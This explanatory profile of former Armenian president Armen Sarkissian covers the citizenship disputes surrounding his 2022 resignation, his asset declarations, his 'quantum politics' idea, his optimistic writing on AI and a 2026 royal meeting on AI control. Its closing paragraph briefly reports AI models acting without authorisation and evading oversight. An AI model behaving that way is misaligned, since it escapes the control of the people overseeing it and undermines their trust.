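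In his letter of 20 January, Sarkissian said he had put about $500,000 into a Park Hyatt hotel on St Kitts after 2009, while he was a private businessman. He said he later understood that the investment came with a passport, which he didn't want, and asked the company that organised the investment to put his citizenship "on hold". In August 2013, shortly before he became ambassador again, he asked his London solicitor to return the passport. In late 2017, as a likely candidate for president, he had the solicitor check and found that nobody had confirmed his requests, and that the man at the company who had been receiving his letters had died. Sarkissian then swore affidavits and filed a formal declaration of renunciation.

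The documents partly support him. OCCRP (2022) found an undated internal record listing the passport as "suspended", which fits a request to put it on hold. OCCRP also dropped the claim about 2009 and reported only that he was a citizen by 2014. The evidence that someone renewed the passport in 2019 is weaker. It consists of an email from Henley & Partners, a firm that helps clients obtain citizenship, which told OCCRP it had no record of dealing with him. Sarkissian said he had never heard of a renewal.

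But his own account puts his eligibility in serious doubt. If he was asking his solicitor to return the passport in August 2013, he was still a citizen of St Kitts about seventeen months into the six-year period. He argued that the hold made a renunciation unnecessary, but a state can suspend a passport without ending the holder's citizenship, and he evidently thought a formal renunciation was worth filing when he was about to run for president. A valid renunciation in the winter of 2017–18 would have ended his dual citizenship before he took office, but far too late to satisfy the six-year requirement.

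Hetq also claimed that every law and appointment he had signed was therefore illegal. Article 124 sets out who may become president but has no provision for cancelling the acts of an ineligible one. The laws, at least, did not depend on Sarkissian, because the speaker could have signed any that he left unsigned. The government continued to treat them as valid.

### The earlier dispute about British citizenship

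Sarkissian had faced a similar question before his election. In February 2018 Hetq found that the British company register still listed him as British in 2014. His representative replied that he had been both Armenian and British from 2002 and renounced his British citizenship in 2011. If that is right, he met the six-year rule by a few months.

The register is weak evidence against him. Companies supplied these details themselves, and an entry could easily stay out of date for years. The British Home Office registers renunciations, so its record would settle the matter.

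The same article of the constitution also requires six years' permanent residence in Armenia, but this requirement has had much less attention. OCCRP reported that company documents listed the United Kingdom as his country of residence. His years as ambassador might reasonably count as residence in Armenia, but he became ambassador only in September 2013, a year and a half into the six-year period.

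In March 2021, during the argument over Gasparyan, 53 lawyers filed a criminal complaint alleging that Sarkissian had hidden his dual citizenship. Investigators declined to open a case, but prosecutors overruled them on 27 April, according to Hetq's *Armenian President Sarkissian Never Declared He Was Director of Company*. NEWS.am reported that the case concerned the falsifying of documents to conceal dual citizenship. After Hetq's report in January 2022, prosecutors added the St Kitts allegation to the case, according to Horizon Weekly's *Allegations about Armen Sarkissian holding dual citizenship at the time of appointment*.

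Pashinyan's part in this is unclear. In Panorama.am's *Opposition MP accuses Pashinyan of hiding data on president's citizenship* (2022), the opposition MP Agnesa Khamoyan says Pashinyan raised Sarkissian's citizenship while in opposition and dropped the subject once in power. She had an obvious interest in embarrassing him, but his alliance did question Sarkissian's eligibility in 2018.

### Which explanation fits better?

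Sarkissian's frustration with the office was real. He had complained about its powers since June 2018, and he told The Spectator that he would not stay "a second longer" if staying impeded Armenia's progress. The Spectator's profile seems to have appeared on 5 January 2022, six days before OCCRP's first letter, so he was probably thinking about leaving before he heard from the journalists. But the criminal case about his British citizenship was already open by then.

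The letters are by far the best explanation for the date of his resignation. He resigned on the day he answered OCCRP's last questions, one day before its deadline. His frustration does not explain the date, because he had stayed through the lost war and the dispute over Gasparyan, when he had better reasons to leave in protest.

Resigning ended Sarkissian's immunity, which is one reason to doubt that he left over his citizenship. Under Article 140 a president is immune while in office, and prosecutors can pursue him for private acts only after he leaves. But staying would have meant defending his eligibility in public and perhaps facing removal by parliament. Most likely, he was already tired of a powerless job and the letters made him leave when he did. The correspondence cannot prove what he was thinking, and Hetq's claim that citizenship was the only reason goes beyond its evidence.

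### Disputes over his declarations

Journalists have also questioned the declarations of assets and interests that Sarkissian filed as ambassador and president. In 2021 Hetq reported that from 2010 to 2019 he had been director of VH Estate, a French company owned by his sister and her daughter. The company had bought property in Paris for €7.51 million. His office replied that the post was unpaid and that the constitution bars a president only from paid work. Gevorg Danielyan, a former justice minister, agreed that Sarkissian had not broken the constitution. But a 2019 rule required officials to declare such posts, and Sarkissian had not done so. The document recording his departure is dated February 2019 but appeared in the French register only in August 2021, after Hetq had asked about it.

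A second dispute concerns a Credit Suisse account that he shared with his sister. It was open from 2006 to 2016 and at one point held 10 million Swiss francs. Hetq found that he had left the money out of his 2013 declaration. Sarkissian said the forms then did not ask for particular bank accounts. He also told OCCRP that it was unclear whether the rules covered him, because he was an unpaid ambassador. Haykuhi Harutiunian, the head of Armenia's Corruption Prevention Commission, disagreed about the forms and told RFE/RL's Armenian Service that officials had been required to list every type of financial asset.

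OCCRP's *U.K. Offshore Ownership Registry Reveals Luxury Properties Owned By Armenian Ex-President's Family* (2024) identified his sister as the owner of five properties in and around London, held through companies in the British Virgin Islands. Two of them had cost £24 million together. Sarkissian told OCCRP that in the 1990s he had entrusted her with the money he earned from software and video games, and that the proceeds of investing it had largely paid for the properties. He had a duty to declare them only if she was holding them for him, and OCCRP did not prove whether she was. His answer also implies that his software and games earned a good deal of money, but his earnings from Wordtris remain unconfirmed.

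Some online biographies state that the Corruption Prevention Commission investigated him for more than a year after he resigned, found the allegations baseless and confirmed that he had disclosed all his private income. They cite no published decision, and the claim is hard to reconcile with what Harutiunian said about the Swiss account. It may be true of his income, a narrower matter than his assets or his directorship. It would not clear him on citizenship, which criminal investigators handle. The National Security Service passed the citizenship case to the Investigative Committee in April 2023, and it was still open when New Dosh's *An investigation into the former president's possible dual citizenship is ongoing* appeared, apparently in early 2026.

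## What has he said about AI, technology and government?

Sarkissian's lectures, interviews and articles mostly return to an argument he began making as president. He says that politics has become fast and unpredictable, which he calls "quantum politics", and that small countries that master technology can benefit from this. He talks freely about almost everything except Armenian politics, and he told AGBU that staying silent about it is the hardest part of his life since resigning.

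### Quantum politics

He explained the idea most fully after the Velvet Revolution, in *President Armen Sarkissian*, published by the business magazine CFI.co. He said that politics was until recently predictable, like Newton's physics, in which anyone who knows a planet's position and speed can calculate where it will be next year, but that popular movements now form and dissolve within weeks. He thinks this is more like quantum physics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles, and he borrows three of its features.

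| Feature | In physics | In Sarkissian's politics |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The theory usually gives only the probability of each result | Upheavals come without warning, as the collapse of the Soviet Union did |
| Connection | Two "entangled" particles give linked results even when far apart | An event in one place sets off others in seemingly random places |
| The observer | Measuring a particle generally changes its state | Each person's newsfeed shows a different version of events, and people act on what they see |

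He also uses "quantum" in the sense of a small packet of energy. He compares this packet to a person with a smartphone, who can now have a large effect on politics without a party or a newspaper.

The 2018 protests are his main example. When Serzh Sargsyan moved from the presidency to the prime minister's office, a movement formed on social media almost at once, outside the established parties. A protester only had to post a message on Facebook for strangers to turn up and block a street. Nobody passed orders down a hierarchy, so the authorities could not find a centre to act against. Armenians abroad joined in. No single act was predictable, but Sarkissian said "the whole stochastic system was delivering whatever was needed" ("stochastic" means involving chance).

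This describes well how the streets filled, but it leaves out Nikol Pashinyan. He walked for two weeks from Gyumri, Armenia's second-largest city, to Yerevan, led the marches there, and took power through a vote in parliament. To change the government, the protests needed a well-known opposition leader and a parliamentary majority, both of which are parts of the old politics.

Sarkissian applies the same idea to disease and financial crises. In a January 2019 lecture at Armenia's National Academy of Sciences, covered by the state news agency Armenpress in *‘Artificial Intelligence will be crucial’*, he said that two hundred years ago a pandemic starting in China would have taken years to reach Europe, whereas today the second case might appear in Argentina or New York. He called such risks quantum "first and foremost due to" their speed. Covid-19 proved him right about the speed a year later,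 but the virus travelled with airline passengers, and epidemiologists can model that with flight data and ordinary equations.

### How much of this is physics?

One objection to quantum politics is that it is an analogy, and a physicist's authority does not extend to it. Sarkissian partly concedes this, telling CFI.co that he could not "directly apply the theory of quantum mechanics to human society" and was using it as a way of thinking or a mathematical method for making predictions.

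He made a stronger claim in May 2025, when he gave the 2024-25 Bernard Brodie Distinguished Lecture on the Conditions of Peace at the University of California, Los Angeles. He argued that because people are part of nature, the laws governing them "should not be very different" from those governing particles. This doesn't follow. Traffic is also part of nature, but predicting a traffic jam doesn't require quantum mechanics, because quantum effects mostly average out in large, warm objects.

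The three features borrowed from quantum physics also mean something different in politics. Facebook exists to carry messages, which entangled particles cannot do. A government surprised by a protest may simply have been badly informed, whereas quantum uncertainty remains however much the physicist knows. And two Facebook users may see different news, while everyone who reads a physicist's instrument sees the same result.

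He made a better comparison when he told the UCLA audience that a million people "start behaving like a body", which reminded him of statistical physics. Physicists use statistical physics to predict what huge numbers of particles will do on average, without following individual particles. They developed it in the nineteenth century, before quantum theory.

*Quantum Cognition in Modern Politics* (2022), published by the Indian think tank Synergia Foundation, quotes Sarkissian and tries to take the analogy further. It likens entanglement to the habit of treating individuals as extensions of their state, so that hatred of a government becomes hatred of a people. It also compares the wave function, which physicists use to calculate where a particle is likely to be, to a forecast of how a pandemic might develop. The article admits that the relevance of quantum mechanics to social science "can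 seem questionable", but replies that the boundaries between disciplines are blurring. This reply is weak, because forecasters used probabilities long before physicists introduced the wave function.

Sarkissian has given no equation for quantum politics and no prediction that could turn out to be false. Psychologists have a better case for applying quantum mathematics to politics. When pollsters ask whether two politicians are honest, the answers depend on which politician comes first, just as the results of two quantum measurements can depend on their order. The mathematics predicts exactly that the share of people who give the same answer to both questions should not depend on the order. Zheng Wang and colleagues tested this on about seventy American surveys in 2014 and found that it held. Their work borrows equations from quantum theory without assuming that anything quantum happens in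 the brain.

He has also claimed more originality than the record supports. At UCLA he said he began this work more than fifteen years earlier and named it quantum politics himself, but the American political scientist Theodore Becker had published a collection of essays called *Quantum Politics* in 1991. In the same lecture he said he introduced "smart power" alongside the "hard" and "soft" power of the Harvard scholar Joseph Nye, and had to explain it to Nye. But Nye was writing about smart power by 2004 and co-chaired a Washington commission on it in 2007.

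### His statements on AI

In the 2019 lecture, Sarkissian treated AI mainly as an opportunity for Armenia. He said it would be "crucial", and that the country should spare no effort to board what he called the moving train of the twenty-first century. He saw a place for Armenia in mathematics, physics and the modelling of complex systems. He also disliked the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" because he thought change had become continuous. In a passage he described as artistic, he compared the world to a body full of nerve fibres that might become conscious with "a little" AI added, but he did not say whether that would be good.

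Sarkissian made his most direct statement about AI in *AI and humans will co-exist, not compete, and AI will serve us*, an April 2020 article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. He wrote that there was "no tangible reason to be afraid of AI". He argued that every industrial revolution had frightened people, from the Luddites who fought mechanisation to those who expected computers to put everyone out of work, but that each had created far more jobs than it destroyed. He expected AI to do the same, and to open more opportunities for women. He added that workers would need new skills, and that schools and universities would have to adapt.

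Even if he is right about jobs, his argument doesn't support the claim in his title. A power loom cannot pursue a goal or hide what it is doing, so the history of looms is weak evidence about whether AI systems will keep serving people. He offered only his belief that they would.

By 2025 he was talking about war, and he told the UCLA audience that a small state cannot raise a huge army but can afford a million drones with AI. He repeated the point in his FOX 11 Los Angeles interview, apparently in 2026, asking whether the side with a million soldiers or the side with a million AI-run drones would win a future war. Armenia had good reason to think about this, because Azerbaijan's drones did great damage to Armenian forces in the 2020 war. But his question assumes that the large country has no drones, and if drones are cheap, a richer neighbour can buy even more of them.

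He also told FOX 11 that international institutions had lost much of their authority, and that countries should adapt "instead of pretending the old system will save us". That loss of authority makes AI more dangerous, since any international limit on AI weapons would need institutions to agree and enforce it. He did not draw that conclusion, and described the danger as falling behind.

His emphasis has moved from jobs and science to military power, but he still thinks AI is coming and a sensible country should acquire it early. He does not discuss people losing control of AI, or propose a specific rule for it, in any of these lectures, articles or interviews. He also writes for the Wall Street Journal, the Daily Telegraph and Time, and may have addressed either subject there.

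His view of social media has changed more. In 2018 he admired it for bringing people onto the streets. At UCLA he worried about young women who compare their lives with the ones they see online, and about paid campaigns that can destroy politicians. A thousand people with fifty false names each, he said, can produce fifty thousand posts, and "the non-truth becomes truth". He proposed no remedy for this either. Language models can now produce those posts without the thousand people, which is a more concrete reason for fear than he acknowledged in 2020.

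### Did he work on early AI?

In the 2020 article, Sarkissian calls himself a "former mathematician, physicist and computer scientist who worked on the early models for" AI. He names no program, paper or colleague, and his known scientific papers are about gravity. He probably means his years as head of the computer modelling department in Yerevan, which Armenpress lists in its 2013 career summary.

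A power-station simulation like the one he has described calculates changes in temperature and pressure from rules the programmer already knows, while the AI systems he was writing about in 2020 mostly learn their own rules from data. His claim is not absurd, because he has said that his model was also useful in machine translation, which was a recognised branch of AI in the 1980s. But the claim rests on his word, and the records support only that he worked in computer modelling.

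### *The Small States Club*

His 2023 book, *The Small States Club: How Small Smart States Can Save the World*, examines nine countries that he considers successful, as well as Armenia, which he does not. Summarising it at UCLA, he argued that small states are resilient because they have always had to struggle to survive. He said the successful ones also find their main resource and use it cleverly under a leader who thinks long term. Qatar used its gas, while Ireland used its people, including an Irish-American diaspora that has produced several US presidents friendly to Ireland. Ireland also attracted investors with low taxes.

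Singapore is his favourite case. It had no oil or gas and three communities who, he says, "hated each other". He credits Lee Kuan Yew, its first prime minister, with uniting them and building a bridge between China and the West. Singapore's universities now hire Nobel prizewinners from America and Europe and give them large laboratories. A student in the audience pointed out that Singapore was authoritarian for much of this time, and asked whether growth was worth the loss of democracy. Sarkissian answered that the two were unconnected, since Norway, Sweden and Denmark are successful democracies. Those countries show that a small state can prosper with democracy, but not that Singapore would have. He had already set the question aside earlier, when he said that human rights and democracy did not interest him in studying Botswana's success.

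A larger problem with the method is that studying only successful states cannot show which of their shared features made them succeed, because small states that failed may have had the same ones. Sarkissian offers one comparison with a less successful country. He says that Turkmenistan has as much gas as Qatar and is "not even close" to it, so gas alone explains nothing. But he puts Qatar's population at 350,000, which is roughly the number of its citizens, while Turkmenistan has several million people. Qatar therefore has many times more gas per citizen. It can also export its gas by sea from its own coast, while Turkmenistan is landlocked.

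He relies heavily on international rankings and quotes them loosely. He told UCLA that eight of the ten most innovative countries were small, and later told AGBU that all ten were. The United Nations' innovation index for 2024 had the United States, Britain, Germany and South Korea in its top ten, so at most six were small. He also said that all ten leaders in digital government were small, with Estonia first. The UN's 2024 ranking put Denmark first and had Britain, South Korea and Australia in the top ten. Small rich countries do very well in these tables, so he had no need to exaggerate. He also uses "small" flexibly, and told one audience they could consider Saudi Arabia a small state because its political influence had been small for its wealth.

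AGBU calls the book a critical and commercial success and lists Henry Kissinger among its admirers. Kissinger was a friend who had encouraged Sarkissian to write it, and Sarkissian says Kissinger's praise was a line for the cover.

Kal Raustiala, the law professor who chaired the UCLA lecture, challenged the book's argument. He said small states had flourished during an unusually peaceful period since 1945, and asked what would happen if large countries went back to seizing land. Sarkissian replied that pressure strengthens a small state's immunity, and that large states such as Germany had done badly in the same conditions. But pressure can also destroy a small state, and Armenia's defeat in 2020, which he explained by saying "we were not smart", is a difficult case for his theory.

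He gives Germany as an example of a large country that was not smart, because it relied on cheap Russian gas when it could have built terminals for shipments from Qatar or America. That criticism looks fair after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also blames Angela Merkel for closing nuclear power stations, and says that human error, not technology, caused the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. He is only half right about Chernobyl, where the operators had disabled safety systems but the reactor's design also made it unstable at low power.

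He recommends that Armenia become a "small state, global nation" that draws on the diaspora's money and talent. He wants to change the constitution's six-year rule on a president's residence and citizenship. He complained that similar rules keep two Armenians abroad out of ministerial office: Noubar Afeyan, a co-founder of the vaccine company Moderna, and Ara Darzi, a surgeon and former British health minister. A country with so many of its ablest people abroad may well want looser rules, but Sarkissian was not a neutral critic of the six-year rule, which was at issue when he resigned.

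### The S20

Sarkissian wants twenty successful small states to form a counterpart to the G20, the group of the world's major economies. He has named Singapore, Botswana, Luxembourg and, with some reservations, Rwanda as examples. The members would set an example, and other small states could try to qualify.

It is less clear what the S20 would do. In the UCLA lecture he called for "a new organization", but in the discussion afterwards he said it should not be an organisation, or a military or economic alliance. In December 2025 AGBU described him as still working on an initiative to create it. The G20 matters because its members control most of the world's economy, and twenty small states would not have that economic weight. Small states can also already meet in the Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore set up at the United Nations in 1992 and that more than a hundred countries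 have joined.

### ATOM

ATOM, short for "Advanced Tomorrow", began as one of Sarkissian's presidential initiatives. He mentioned it in one sentence of the 2020 article, saying it would help Armenia use science and technology to build a better future.

The present ATOM is a non-profit for health, wellbeing and longevity that he founded with his son Vartan. It held its first conference in Singapore in 2023 and another in London in November 2024. AGBU describes it as an institute based in the United States, and reports that Sarkissian expects AI and quantum computing to transform medicine. He has called the National University of Singapore a partner. ATOM's known work so far consists of conferences, so it resembles the meetings he used to organise at Eurasia House more than a research institute.

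Some of his remarks on health seem at odds with the project. At UCLA he said he did not know whether Moderna's Covid vaccine had been useful, because he had spent ten days in hospital with the disease despite five vaccinations. One patient's illness cannot settle that question, but large trials and hospital records showed that the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness.

### The meeting at Dumfries House

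On 17 September 2026 King Charles brought together AI executives, officials and researchers at Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland. According to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), the guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) had reported that the King would listen rather than give his views, but he asked the guests for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

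They did not agree on how to provide it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently suggested that companies and countries plan a coordinated slowdown. Huang, who opposes slowing down, said that each company should hold back a product until it is safe. The Ditchley Foundation facilitated the talks, in which about thirty people considered whether shared principles could guide the use of AI. Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that the executives made no public commitments.

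*ՀՀ 4-րդ նախագահը ՄԹ թագավորի հրավերով մասնակցել է ԱԲ զարգացմանը նվիրված քննարկման* (2026), in the Armenian newspaper Aravot, reports that Sarkissian attended a discussion on AI development at the invitation of the British King. He had known Charles since at least 2013, when his charity helped with the then prince's visit to Armenia, and that probably explains the invitation better than any work on AI.

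The day before the meeting, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of concerning behaviour by its models, including acting without authorisation and evading oversight. These incidents are hard to reconcile with Sarkissian's assurance in 2020 that AI would serve people. It is unclear whether he has changed his mind, because neither ABC News nor Stan mentions him in its report of what the guests said.
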